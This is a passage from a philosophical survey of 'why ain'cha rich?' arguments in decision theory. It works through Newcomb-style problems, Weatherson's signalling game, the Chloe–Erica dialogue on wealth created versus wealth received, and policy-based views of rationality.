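Arntzenius used these totals to answer the one-boxers' taunt, because here the evidential reasoners foreseeably end up poorer. *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price 2011), the preprint of the 2012 paper that contains the foreseeability version of the argument, objects, among other things, that he averages over the wrong population of acts. People who back the Red Sox do $1 better than people who heard the same announcement and bet the other way. They are $1.40 per game behind overall only because they hear good news much less often. A woman who has heard that she will lose cannot join the people who heard that they would win, so their winnings are no guide to what she should do.

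Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that her acts affect the past. A bettor who trusts the predictor, hears that she will lose and still thinks she could make either bet must hold the strange belief that whichever team she backs will lose. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also found the example odd, because it involves predictions about whether bets will win and because it concerns only long-run tendencies.

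A causal reasoner may not even earn the $70. Backing the Yankees has the higher causal value for her only if their probability of winning is above two-thirds. The average of 70 cents depends on an assumption Arntzenius makes in a footnote, that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make, which lets her keep this probability at 90% after the announcement. But a causal reasoner who knows her own theory cannot do this. If she hears that she will lose, whichever team she expects to back looks like the worse bet, and Wells concludes that her theory gives her unstable advice.

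Arntzenius's diagnosis of Harry's mistake also causes trouble for two-boxers. If a good division into states must be uncorrelated with people's choices, then "box full" and "box empty" are a bad division in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius, a two-boxer, acknowledges the correlation but keeps the division. He recommends avoiding such correlations only in normal cases, where causal and evidential reasoners can agree on what to do.

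### Two transparent boxes

In another of Arntzenius's examples, both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the first box if he forecasts that the agent will take only that box even when she can see what is in both. Suppose he is right 90% of the time. We can then compare people who always take only the first box with people who always take both.

| | First box full | First box empty | Average |
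|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the first box | $1,000,000 (90% of rounds) | $0 (10%) | $900,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 (10% of rounds) | $1,000 (90%) | $101,000 |

These are the same averages that Eva and Casey earned in the original problem. But Eva now takes both boxes, as she would after looking in Viewcomb, and is as poor as Casey. Arntzenius calls the people who still take one box "insane". Everybody can foresee that these people will be richer than followers of either theory, but he does not think this makes them more rational.

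Schwarz reports that Ahmed sets this gap aside by restricting what counts as foreseeable. Ahmed's position is consistent, but it makes the wealth gap in the original problem look less impressive. The gap here is just as large and just as predictable, yet Ahmed does not count it as evidence against taking both boxes. The two cases differ only in what the poorer people knew when they chose.

Followers of *functional decision theory*, a form of the logical decision theory mentioned earlier, do not need this answer because they take one box here too. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain, the theory treats an agent's decision procedure as an abstract object, like a computer program, that other people can also run or simulate. Its formula for expected utility has the same form as causal decision theory's, but it counts the forecast among the things the agent influences, even when the agent can see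 the money.

A person who always takes only the first box will find it empty in a tenth of the rounds and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Weatherson thinks cases where a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake are especially damaging to theories that recommend this. But the predictor's exact rule matters. If he considers only what the agent would do on seeing a million, a follower of functional decision theory can plan to take both boxes when the first is empty without making the predictor any less likely to fill it.

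### A signalling game

Weatherson's game has no light or fee, and the players differ at only one point. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the player but not to a predictor called Demon. The player publicly announces "Up" or "Down", and Demon then guesses how the coin landed. Demon is rewarded only for guessing correctly. The player receives the following utility.

| Coin | Choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
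|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, Demon forecasts the player's strategy, meaning what she will do after heads and after tails. His forecasts are almost perfect, and nothing the player does can affect them. If her announcement reveals how the coin landed, Demon guesses accordingly. If it gives him no information or surprises him, he tosses his own coin.

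After heads, Up yields at least 40 and Down yields nothing, so everyone chooses Up and Demon expects this. The disagreement is about what to do after tails, when the player's average returns are as follows:

| | Demon forecast Up after tails | Demon forecast Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Up | 34 | 40 |
| Player chooses Down | 22 | 44 |

If Demon forecast Up after tails, he expected Up whatever the coin showed. He then learns nothing from an announcement of Up and is surprised by an announcement of Down. He guesses at random in both cases, so Up yields 34 on average (40 or 28) and Down yields 22 (0 or 44). If he forecast Down after tails, he takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails, so Up yields 40 and Down yields 44.

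An evidential reasoner expects Demon to have foreseen whatever she does, so she compares 34 with 44 and chooses Down. Her choices always reveal to Demon how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Causal decision theory has no single answer, because Up is better under one forecast and Down is better under the other. Weatherson counts four families of causal theories that disagree here. On Gallow's version, the player weighs what each option would gain her. Up is better by 12 if Demon forecast Up, while Down is better by only 4 if he forecast Down, so she chooses Up. She therefore chooses Up however the coin lands, and Demon can only guess. Four outcomes are equally likely, and her average is

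(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson defend causal theories that agree with evidential decision theory in such cases, so people who follow these theories would also average 42. In James Joyce's version, the choice depends on how likely the player thought she was to choose each option when she started deliberating. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco allow either option. The game therefore does not show that causal reasoners as a group earn more than evidential reasoners.

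We can see where the gap comes from by separating the two results of the coin toss.

| | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential reasoner | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Follower of Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

The evidential reasoner earns 10 more after tails, where the two agents choose differently. After heads, they make the same choice, but she earns 180 less because Demon knows what her announcement means.

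Weatherson then replaces the payoff of 400 with a variable x. Up remains the better choice after heads as long as x is above zero. The player can receive x only if the coin lands heads, so neither theory takes it into account after tails, where the two disagree. A follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x) / 4, which is more than the evidential reasoner's 42 only if x is more than 60. She is slightly richer than the evidential reasoner if x is 61 and slightly poorer if x is 59, though neither of them chooses differently in the two cases.

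On both theories, an agent should decide based on what can still happen. The overall averages show which theory would have been best for her to adopt before the coin toss, and Weatherson thinks it is a mistake to judge such theories this way. He is not arguing for Gallow's theory, whose followers two-box and so earn less in Newcomb's problem. The game also would not satisfy Wells's equal-opportunity condition, because after heads, Demon's forecast puts the follower of Gallow's theory in much better circumstances than the evidential reasoner, and neither woman can affect that forecast when she chooses.

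### Three ways to individuate a choice

Ahmed holds that people face the same choice if they have the same information when they choose. Schwarz holds that they face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same. On his view, someone choosing between a million and a million plus a thousand faces a different choice from someone choosing between nothing and a thousand. Supporters of functional decision theory argue for it by grouping people according to the abstract problem they face before anyone observes anything, though Schwarz says he is not sure how they would define these groups in general.

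The table shows which option earns more under each way of comparing people. We assume that the predictors in the two box problems are right 90% of the time and that the other two predictors are perfect.

| | Same information | Same facts outside their control | Same problem before any observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxing, by $799,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | One-boxing, by $799,000 |
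| Two transparent boxes | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | One-boxing, by $799,000 |
| Yankees and Red Sox, with a tip | Red Sox, by $1 | No comparison | Yankees, by $1.40 |
| Signalling game, after tails | Down, by 10 | Up by 12 or Down by 4, depending on the forecast | Up, by 85 |

We can't compare different bets in the betting case because the predictor is perfect. Once we hold fixed his announcement and the winner of the game, only one bet is possible.

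The first column matches the advice of evidential decision theory because the average return to people who had the same information and chose A is an estimate of V(A). According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, we can make this estimate without knowing what causes what. The second column favours any option that is better in every circumstance, which is when all causal reasoners agree on it. The third column ranks whole strategies by what they earn. In a simple problem like Coin Toss, all three methods favour the same option, so nobody has to choose between the methods.

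All three ways of grouping people also have some appeal outside decision theory. If two doctors have identical test results, we may judge their prescriptions by the same standard even if one patient turns out to have a rare allergy. Schwarz, however, thinks a rational person does the best she can in the situation she is given. The broadest grouping is the natural one for advising people who have not yet entered the problem, so it matters to anyone judging whole policies.

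But they all have drawbacks. If we hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, we get a clear winner only when one option is better in every circumstance. After tails in the signalling game, we would still need to decide how much weight to give each of Demon's possible forecasts. The broadest class has the problem of Schwarz's dinner. Without some rule for how much of the situation to leave out, we could say that all the guests faced the same menu.

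Isaacs and Levinstein's example raises a problem for grouping people by their information. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John now sees a red light. He doesn't know which round it is, but he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red.

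Paying does nothing to prevent torture, but it makes red lights more common and therefore less alarming. In the version that is easiest to calculate, another coin decides which round's light is bright and which is dim, so John never has exactly the same experience twice. His probability of torture is 90% if he does not pay and about 87% if he does. He cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so he should pay according to evidential decision theory. We can use the probabilities in the example to work out what would happen to 200 captives who always pay and 200 who never do.

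| | Always pay | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
| Captives tortured | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Captives tortured, among those who ever see red | 99 of 118 | 99 of 118 |
| Occasions of seeing red that belong to tortured captives | 189 of 218 | 180 of 200 |

The payers do better only if we count occasions of seeing red, and only because paying gave them extra ones. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that arguments from riches count against evidential decision theory here, since everyone can foresee that payers will suffer just as much torture and have less money. John decides on a particular occasion without knowing which round it is, and his evidential values depend on what he believes then, so an evidentialist would struggle to avoid this result by comparing captives instead of occasions. Isaacs and Levinstein add that requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably change the advice, but they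 are sceptical of such requirements, which sometimes rule out every option.

### Can the argument persuade anyone who does not already accept it?

Lewis thought that arguments from riches lead to a standoff, and the philosopher Adam Bales has defended a similar view. He holds that comparing people's returns is fair only if their circumstances are alike except for their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Both sides can accept this condition because they understand "make a difference" differently. If it means "cause", comparing Eva with Casey is unfair because their boxes were not equally full. If it means "give evidence of", the contents of their boxes may differ without making the comparison unfair. One-boxers can therefore use the wealth gap against causal decision theory only if they have already rejected the causal reading, which in effect means rejecting the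 theory. Bales thinks it would be equally circular to argue for causal decision theory by claiming that rational choices are those that make a difference, and then assuming that the difference must be causal.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) argue in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* that the taunts lead to the same deadlock. A two-boxer can ask a one-boxer why she is not *richer*, since she left $1,000 behind. The one-boxer can borrow Lewis's reply and say that the extra money was reserved for the irrational. Each has reasons by her own standards, but not by the other's. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that both choices are open to ridicule, and that looking absurd is different from being irrational.

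An evidentialist's best answer to Bales is that the agent has to be able to use the comparison. Casey can identify the people who share her information, but she cannot tell whether to compare herself with people who had full boxes or people who had empty ones, because she does not know whether hers is full. This reason for grouping people by their information does not depend on accepting V. In Newcomb's problem, however, Casey does not need to know which group she belongs to, because two-boxing earns $1,000 more in both. The answer is stronger in problems like the signalling game, where the best option depends on a fact the agent does not know. Bales therefore seems right about Newcomb's problem, but his argument implies only that we cannot choose between the two readings of "make a difference" by looking at who is rich, not that the readings are equally plausible.

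Schwarz goes further and claims that arguments from riches *always* beg the question in the debate between decision rules. He agrees with Ahmed's complaint that two-boxers have no neutral reason for comparing only people whose boxes have the same contents. But he thinks Ahmed has no neutral reason for grouping people by their information either, and that supporters of functional decision theory have none for their method.

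"Always" is too strong if it covers every rule. In Coin Toss, Watson and Dudley have the same information and meet the same circumstances equally often, so Dudley's losses are good evidence against any rule that requires him to pay $3,000 for a free box. The charge holds only where the rival theories differ on whom to compare. Even in those cases, an evidentialist can point out that we often judge decisions by what people knew at the time, as we did with the doctors, and that many causal reasoners would agree.

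But she can agree to this without accepting V. Suppose two groups of patients have identical medical records, and the group that takes a certain drug recovers more often. If that group was already healthier in ways the records do not show, its recovery rate will exaggerate how much the drug helps. A causal reasoner thinks the wealth of one-boxers is misleading in the same way, since they differ from two-boxers in what their boxes contain. To answer her, an evidentialist has to claim that such a hidden difference does not matter if the agent's only evidence of it is her own choice. The two sides disagree about that claim in Newcomb's problem, so Schwarz's charge is correct in the case where evidentialists most want to use the argument.

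Weatherson claims that evidentialists cannot coherently use the argument. If the strategy that foreseeably earns more on average is always the rational one, the signalling game counts against their theory. They also cannot excuse the result by appealing to different beliefs, as Ahmed did in his reply to Wells, because after tails every player thinks that she would have chosen Up after heads and that Demon foresaw this. An evidential reasoner who knows her own theory will also expect Demon to have forecast Down after tails, but neither her rule nor Gallow's uses that expectation.

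The evidentialist's best answer is to apply the principle to single choices and compare only people with the same information. After tails, people who choose Down get 44 and people who choose Up get 34. After heads, everyone chooses Up. Evidential decision theory therefore never recommends an option that the player can foresee will do worse, and the evidentialist's low average comes from rounds in which she and her rival choose alike. The same principle favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so she can give this answer and defend one-boxing without contradicting herself.

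This answer works against Weatherson, but it makes the evidentialist more vulnerable to Schwarz's charge, because the restricted principle again amounts to the instruction to maximise V. If she goes back to counting everyone's total winnings, her argument no longer presupposes her theory, but she must accept that it favours the people who leave $1,000 behind in a transparent box.

Supporters of functional decision theory can accept that result, and Weatherson leaves open whether they can use arguments from riches. In his signalling game, a player who chose her whole strategy by its average return would choose Up every time if x were 400, but would choose Down after tails if x were below 60. She would always be at least as rich as the other two players, but her choice after tails would depend on a payoff she could no longer receive.

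## Wealth received and wealth created by a choice

Chloe, the two-boxer in *Riches and Rationality*, thinks it would be too drastic for a two-boxer to deny that rational choice has anything to do with getting rich, since making money is the point of the game she and Erica have played. Erica holds that a person chooses rationally if and only if nobody facing the same choice could expect to make more in the long run. Chloe wants a connection that gives Erica no credit for the million. She makes four proposals, and gives up the first three when Erica finds problems with them.

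Chloe starts from the idea that she and Erica should have had equal opportunities. She first suggests that each circumstance should occur as often as the agent thinks it likely, so that everyone finds the box full equally often. But Erica points out that the probability of a full box depends on how likely Chloe is to take both boxes. If t is her probability of two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.9 − 0.8t, which is 90% if she is sure to take one box and 10% if she is sure to take both. Chloe decides to use the probability she would have after choosing.

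Her calculations need one new quantity:

R(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) · u(AK)

This is what someone who chooses B should expect option A would bring on average in the long run. When A and B are the same option, it equals the evidential value V(A). So Chloe and Erica agree about how much each of them can expect to collect, but disagree about which averages to compare.

### Both options in one long run

Erica calls an option A irrational if the alternative B does better in B's long run than A does in A's, that is, if R(B | B) > R(A | A). Chloe's first proposal compares both options in A's long run, so that choosing A is irrational if and only if R(B | A) > R(A | A).

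In Newcomb's problem, this gives the answer she wants, that one-boxers choose irrationally. They would have averaged $1,000 more in their own rounds by taking both boxes, while two-boxers would have averaged $1,000 less in theirs by taking one.

Erica then reminds her of another game, in which they had to open either a black door or a white one. The predictor had put $100 behind the door it expected them *not* to open, and its forecasts were 80% reliable. For someone who opens the black door,

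R(black | black) = 0.2 × $100 = $20

R(white | black) = 0.8 × $100 = $80

so opening the black door is irrational. The game is symmetrical, so opening the white door is irrational too. The philosopher William Harper was willing to say that there is no rational choice in such cases, but Chloe thinks there must be one.

### Mixing the two doors

Chloe remembers that she wavered during the door game. Whenever she leaned towards the black door, the money seemed more likely to be behind the white one, and vice versa. She ended up leaning towards neither, since both doors looked equally good, and just picked one. This suggests to her that we should evaluate *strategies* instead of acts. A strategy can specify the probability of choosing each option. On her second proposal, a strategy S is irrational if and only if, in the long run that a follower of S should expect, another strategy would do better.

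If Chloe opens each door half the time, the money will be behind each door half the time. Always opening the black door would then average $50, as would always opening the white one. Chloe concludes that nothing beats her 50/50 strategy. Any other strategy favours one door, which makes the money more likely to be behind the other, so always opening that other door would be better.

However, Erica calculates that the 50/50 strategy itself averages only $20. The predictor forecasts which door Chloe will actually open and is right 80% of the time.

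| | Chloe opens black | Chloe opens white |
|---|---|---|
| Money behind black | 10 rounds | 40 rounds |
| Money behind white | 40 rounds | 10 rounds |

She finds the money in 20 rounds out of 100. Chloe got her figure of $50 by assuming 25 rounds in each cell, as there would be if her choices were unrelated to where the money was.

The second proposal has the same fault as the first, because it implies that every strategy is irrational. Every strategy averages $20 in its own long run, but in any long run one of the doors hides the money at least half the time, and always opening that door would average at least $50.

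Chloe asks whether the predictor might foresee only her strategy and not how the dice will land. If so, her figure of $50 would be correct. But the producers did not let contestants use coins or dice, so whatever settles her choice must happen in her brain, and the predictor has seen scans of her brain.

### Why prediction gets in the way of equal opportunities

The trouble with the second proposal is more general than an arithmetical slip. Let b be the proportion of rounds in which Chloe opens the black door, and q the proportion in which the money is behind it. If the predictor is 80% reliable about both doors, then

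q = 0.2b + 0.8(1 − b), and so b = (0.8 − q) / 0.6

Fixing how often the money is behind each door also fixes how often Chloe opens each door. If q is one half, b must be one half too. Now suppose that another player always opens the black door in Chloe's rounds. That player finds the money half the time. The predictor is therefore right about her only half the time, so putting her strategy into Chloe's long run has made her unpredictable.

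This also happens in Newcomb's problem. If Casey took both boxes in Eva's rounds, she would find the million 90% of the time, so the predictor would be wrong about her just as often. Erica thinks this discredits the attempt to equalise opportunities, because it compares a predictable person with an unpredictable one. She thinks a fair comparison must treat both as predictable if either is, so each must face her own long run of rounds.

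A two-boxer can tolerate this in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better by $1,000 however often the box is full and however reliable the predictor is. But which door is better depends on where the money is, so changing the predictor's reliability can change the result. Wells avoided this difficulty in Newcomb Coin Toss by having a fair coin determine what was in the box, so the predictor controlled only the light.

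### Pretending to be unpredictable

Chloe next tries to make the comparison fair in the opposite way. If other people cannot be predictable in her long run, she will suppose that she is not predictable either. She evaluates strategies by their *unpredictable return*,

R*(S′ | S) = Σ P(K | S) · Σ P(A | S′) · u(AK)

where the first sum runs over the circumstances and the second over the acts. Because the probability of each act depends only on the strategy S′, the formula ignores any correlation between what the agent does and which circumstance she is in. On Chloe's third proposal, S is irrational if and only if some other strategy has a higher unpredictable return in the long run that S leads her to expect. The 50/50 strategy in the door game now passes, because it and all its rivals have an unpredictable return of $50. In choices between two options, the proposal approves exactly the strategies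 that count as equilibria in the version of causal decision theory defended by Brian Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce, so an objection to it is also an objection to a theory that philosophers actually hold.

Erica's objection is the envelope game. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor forecast that the player would take Y, and nothing if it forecast that she would take X. The forecasts are 90% reliable. If Chloe takes X with probability x, the probability that X contains the money is

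0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.8x

The two envelopes look equally good when this probability is 20%, which happens when x is 7/8. Every strategy then has an unpredictable return of $20, so the only strategy the third proposal permits Chloe is to take X seven times out of eight. It is irrational even to take the guaranteed $20 every time, since someone who does that should expect X to contain $100 nine times out of ten.

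Chloe can in fact be predicted, so X pays her only one time in ten when she takes it. Her average is

1/8 × $20 + 7/8 × 0.1 × $100 = $11.25

Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. When she asks why Chloe isn't rich, Chloe starts to answer that nobody could have done better in her long run, but soon realises that this is false, because Y contained $20 in all of her rounds. Chloe would have done as well as anybody only if the predictor had predicted badly, and she knows that it predicts well. Her returns in an imaginary long run where nobody can predict her are no guide to how to choose in the one she expects to face.

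### What a choice adds

Chloe now stops looking for a single long run in which to compare people. She accepts Erica's view that each person should be judged in their own long run, but she wants to judge them by how much of their final wealth their choices brought them, instead of by the total.

The wealth that A creates is the average difference between what it pays and what the alternative B would have paid in the same circumstances:

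C(A) = Σ P(K | A) · [u(AK) − u(BK)] = R(A | A) − R(B | A)

If the result is negative, choosing A squanders that amount. Under Chloe's fourth proposal, choosing A is irrational if and only if it creates less wealth than choosing B, or squanders more. She compares C(A) with C(B), calculating each for its own long run.

| | Average received | Alternative in the same rounds | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
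| One-boxing | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Two-boxing | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Black door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| White door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

The proposal recommends two-boxing, permits either door, and recommends taking X in the envelope game. Someone who opens the black door squanders $60, but she would have squandered the same amount by opening the white one, and Chloe forgives squandering that nobody could have avoided. Chloe does not forgive Erica for one-boxing, because Erica could have chosen an option that squandered nothing.

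The first proposal classified options only by whether they create or squander wealth, so it counted both doors as bad choices. The fourth measures how much, so it can rank two options that both squander wealth. The amount squandered is the average regret, which researchers also use to measure how well learning programs perform.

### Inheritances and bank balances

Erica asks why anyone should care about wealth created rather than wealth held. Chloe replies that we would not call a man a wise investor just because he was rich if he had inherited most of his money. We would want to know what his investments contributed to his fortune, which depends on how large the fortune would have been if he had invested differently. In Chloe's view, the predictor gave Erica an inheritance of a million dollars, and Erica's choice then reduced her fortune by $1,000.

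Erica suggests measuring instead how much a person's fortune grows from just before her choice to just after it. Hers grew by a million, and Chloe's by a thousand. Chloe answers with another version of the game. The day before the choice, the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account if it expects her to leave the transparent box and its $1,000 behind. The player isn't allowed to check her balance, and her only choice is whether to take that box. Both women think this is the same problem in every way that matters, and Erica would still leave the box. But her fortune would not grow when she chose, while Chloe's would grow by $1,000. So Erica's measure depends on when the player receives the million. Chloe's measure gives the same answer in both versions, because it compares what a player has with what she would have had if she had chosen differently.

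Erica then says she gave up the thousand to get the million. Chloe replies that giving up the thousand didn't get her anything. Even in an imagined series of games, what a player does in one round has no effect on later forecasts, so the predictor could have made all its forecasts before the first round. Erica grants that she did not *cause* the predictor to give her the money, but she still thinks she deserves credit for it, because leaving the thousand behind is evidence that the million is there.

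The bank version answers Erica's suggestion about growing fortunes, but it does not settle who deserves credit for the million. An evidential reasoner can still leave the transparent box for the same reason as before, and she has never claimed that doing so would change her balance. "Created" is already a causal term, so someone who rejects the causal view of rationality has no reason to judge a choice by the wealth it creates.

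### Ten dollars or twenty

Erica's main objection to the fourth proposal is that she has $20 every time in the envelope game, while Chloe averages $10.

Chloe answers that Erica assumes rationality always leads to riches. In her view, circumstances can leave rational people poor, and they do so here. She judges people by what they do with the money available to them, not by how much is available. A person who takes X should expect the better envelope to contain $20 on average, and she gets $10 of that. A person who takes Y should expect it to contain $90 on average, and she gets $20.

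Chloe is right that people's wealth can depend on things that have nothing to do with their choices. Suppose a sponsor pays every player an extra $80 whenever X is empty, whichever envelope they take. People who take X usually get this bonus, and now average $82. People who take Y rarely get it, and average $28. The bonus reverses which group is richer, but it doesn't change the difference between the envelopes in any circumstance. The wealth created by the choice is still −$10 for people who take X and −$70 for people who take Y. An evidential reasoner would switch from Y to X because of the bonus, and Chloe would say that the reasoner was chasing another inheritance.

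But this does not explain why Chloe should take X in the original game. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer takes all the money available to her and would have been poorer if she had taken one box. A person who takes X cannot say this, only that Erica wasted more. Her poverty is not due to a lack of opportunities, because she could have had $20 in every round and knew it.

The third and fourth proposals are closely related, though it may also seem odd for Chloe to replace a strategy that averages $11.25 with advice that averages $10. *Riches and Rationality* notes in an early draft that, in a choice between two options, the one that squanders less also has the higher probability in equilibrium. Here the equilibrium probability of taking X is 70/(10 + 70), or 7/8. If Chloe gives up the third proposal, she gives up the claim that she did as well as anyone could have. The fourth proposal does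 not include that claim, so it avoids Erica's objection to that excuse, but it does not make Chloe any richer.

The advice can look worse if the prize is smaller. If X contains $z instead of $100 when the predictor forecasts Y, people who take X squander an average of 20 − 0.1z dollars, and people who take Y squander an average of 0.9z − 20 dollars. People who take X therefore squander less whenever z is more than 40, but they average more than $20 only if z is more than 200. With a prize of $50, for example, Chloe would give up a certain $20 for an average of $5 because she would squander $15 by taking X, while Erica would squander $25 by taking Y.

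Chloe can object that a player who is going to take Y should expect to find more money in X, but the same objection applies to X, because a player who is going to take X should expect to find more in Y. Under the fourth proposal, she should follow the stronger of these two reasons to switch, which is a coherent way to break the deadlock. The inheritance analogy supports ignoring money that the agent's choice did not bring her, but it does not help her choose when, whichever option she takes, the other would have left her better off.

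### Other ways to take both boxes

A two-boxer who finds Chloe's advice silly can reject her measure without becoming a one-boxer. *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* (Gallow, 2024) describes a rival theory by Jack Spencer that requires two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better however likely the agent thinks she is to do it. Sometimes each of two options would look worse than the other once the agent had chosen it. On Spencer's theory, roughly, she should then take the one with the higher return in its own long run, which in the envelope game is the $20.

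Spencer also objects to the fourth proposal, which he calls *MaxRat*. Suppose that Amelia has to choose between two envelopes and is certain that the predictor has foreseen her choice. The predictor put $1 in the first envelope if it forecast that she would take the first, or $2 in the second if it forecast that she would take the second, and left the other envelope empty. Taking the second creates $2 and taking the first creates $1, so MaxRat requires her to take the second. But if Amelia knows that she will take the first, she can infer that it contains $1 and that the second is empty. Spencer thinks it must be permissible for her to choose an option if she knows both that she will choose it and that it is the best one available.

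Gallow admits that MaxRat conflicts with this principle, but he argues that ordinary causal decision theory and Spencer's theory do too. If the prize in the second envelope is raised to $100 and the agent is 99% sure he will take the first, the causal value of the first envelope is 0.99 × $1 = $0.99, and that of the second is 0.01 × $100 = $1. On both theories, he should take the second. Yet Gallow thinks 99% confidence can be enough for the agent to know that he will take the first, in which case he also knows that the first is better. People also buy insurance they know they will not need, as long as the remaining risk is serious enough. If Gallow is right that knowledge is compatible with a small chance of error, the principle is false and Spencer's objection fails.

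David James Barnett and Abelard Podgorski give the same advice as Chloe in choices between two options. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* compares every option with every other and picks one based on the overall results. Their theories and Gallow's also resemble an earlier one in Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. Wedgwood wanted to stay close to causal decision theory while accommodating some well-known counterexamples to it.

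### More than two options

With three or more options, the comparisons can form a cycle. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), Gallow gives each comparison a strength, which is the difference between the wealth that the two options create relative to each other. He starts with the strongest comparison and works down, discarding any that would complete a cycle with those he has already accepted. Followers of this theory earned more than evidential reasoners in Weatherson's signalling game.

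A why-ain'cha-rich argument can support an option that is worse than another in every circumstance. In an example by Spencer and Wells, an agent points to a white box or a black box and gets what is inside. A predictor has put $100 in the box it predicted she would not choose. The predictor is always right about people who point with their left hand, but only half the time about people who point with their right. Using the right hand costs a small fee, say $1.

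Pointing to a box with the left hand is always $1 better than pointing to the same box with the right, but this comparison has a strength of only $2. The comparison between pointing to one box with the right hand and pointing to the other with the left has a strength of $98. Someone who points left-handed at the white box finds it empty, and would have gained $99 by paying the $1 fee to point right-handed at the black one. Someone who points right-handed at the black box should expect that pointing left-handed at the white one would have been only $1 better. The comparisons form a circle, and under Gallow's method the agent keeps the strong ones and uses her right hand.

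Most people would probably agree, since left-handed pointers get nothing and right-handed pointers average $49. But Chloe's first objection was that Erica would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, whatever the predictor had forecast. By the same reasoning, the agent here should use her left hand. Gallow replies that the agent always has *some* reason to prefer an option that is better in every circumstance, and that stronger reasons override it only in unusual cases. Newcomb's problem has only two options, so nothing can override that reason there.

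The theory makes people richer in the example with the two hands, but not in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer. If the seller's errors are split equally, as assumed earlier, buying box 1 rather than declining squanders $0.25 on average, because the buyer could have kept her money. Declining rather than buying box 1 squanders about $1.63 on average, because the seller usually fills both boxes for people she expects to decline. The two boxes are equally good compared with each other, so an agent who follows Gallow's method will buy one of them. Chloe could say that she is again being punished for being rational. But she began with her own money, and she paid it to a stranger who made the offer because people who reason like her would accept it. If creating wealth shows rationality, it is hard to see why a rational person should make a purchase that leaves her poorer on average than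 declining would.

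## Judging acts and judging policies

Each of Chloe's proposals judges a single choice, given what the predictor has already done. Some philosophers think we should instead use success to judge the policies people follow. On their view, it hardly matters that Eva could have left with another $1,000 on a particular day. Her policy makes her far richer than Casey, and they think a theory of rationality should recommend such policies.

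### Rules that serve their followers

David Gauthier defended a view of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to show that it is rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit the agent more. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) sets out the argument before attacking it. People can often tell whether someone means to keep her word, and they will not make agreements with a person who would break them whenever it suited her. A trustworthy person therefore gains more from the agreements she can enter than she loses by keeping them. Gauthier concluded that we should judge dispositions by self-interest, instead of separate acts. On his view, a disposition is rational if the agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

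Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" (1990) works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later does so because of that resolution, even if she would then do better by abandoning the plan. Meacham (2010) writes more cautiously, in *Binding and Its Consequences*, that if we expect followers of one theory to be generally richer than followers of another, this seems to be a prima facie reason to favour the first theory, though other considerations might outweigh it. Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that their position is consistent, and gives one-boxers no reason to stop treating the riches as evidence.

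A policy of always taking the better option can also go wrong where nobody predicts anything. Meacham discusses an example by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, a loss worth 10 to her. Taking any one piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many others, so she is always better off taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. A policy of taking the first hundred pieces and refusing the rest would have left her with almost 1.

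Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 when a decision rule is *self-recommending*, meaning that someone who used it to choose among rules would choose it. Meacham shows that neither evidential nor causal decision theory always passes this test. An evidential reasoner would choose a policy of taking only the first of two transparent boxes before she sees them. A causal reasoner would choose a policy of stopping somewhere before Satan makes his first offer. Neither would follow her chosen policy when the time came to act.

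### A trial of decision theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a medicine. The scientist varies one thing, the *independent variable*, keeps other differences from interfering, and observes how something else responds. The decision theorist does this in a thought experiment, where the response that matters is how far people achieve their aims.

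Greene wants to start from results instead of axioms, an idea he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who relied on it would pick at random and win half the time. In practice, a large majority name heads, so players win more than half the time. Schelling held that the best rule players can find for such a game is rational, whatever its justification.

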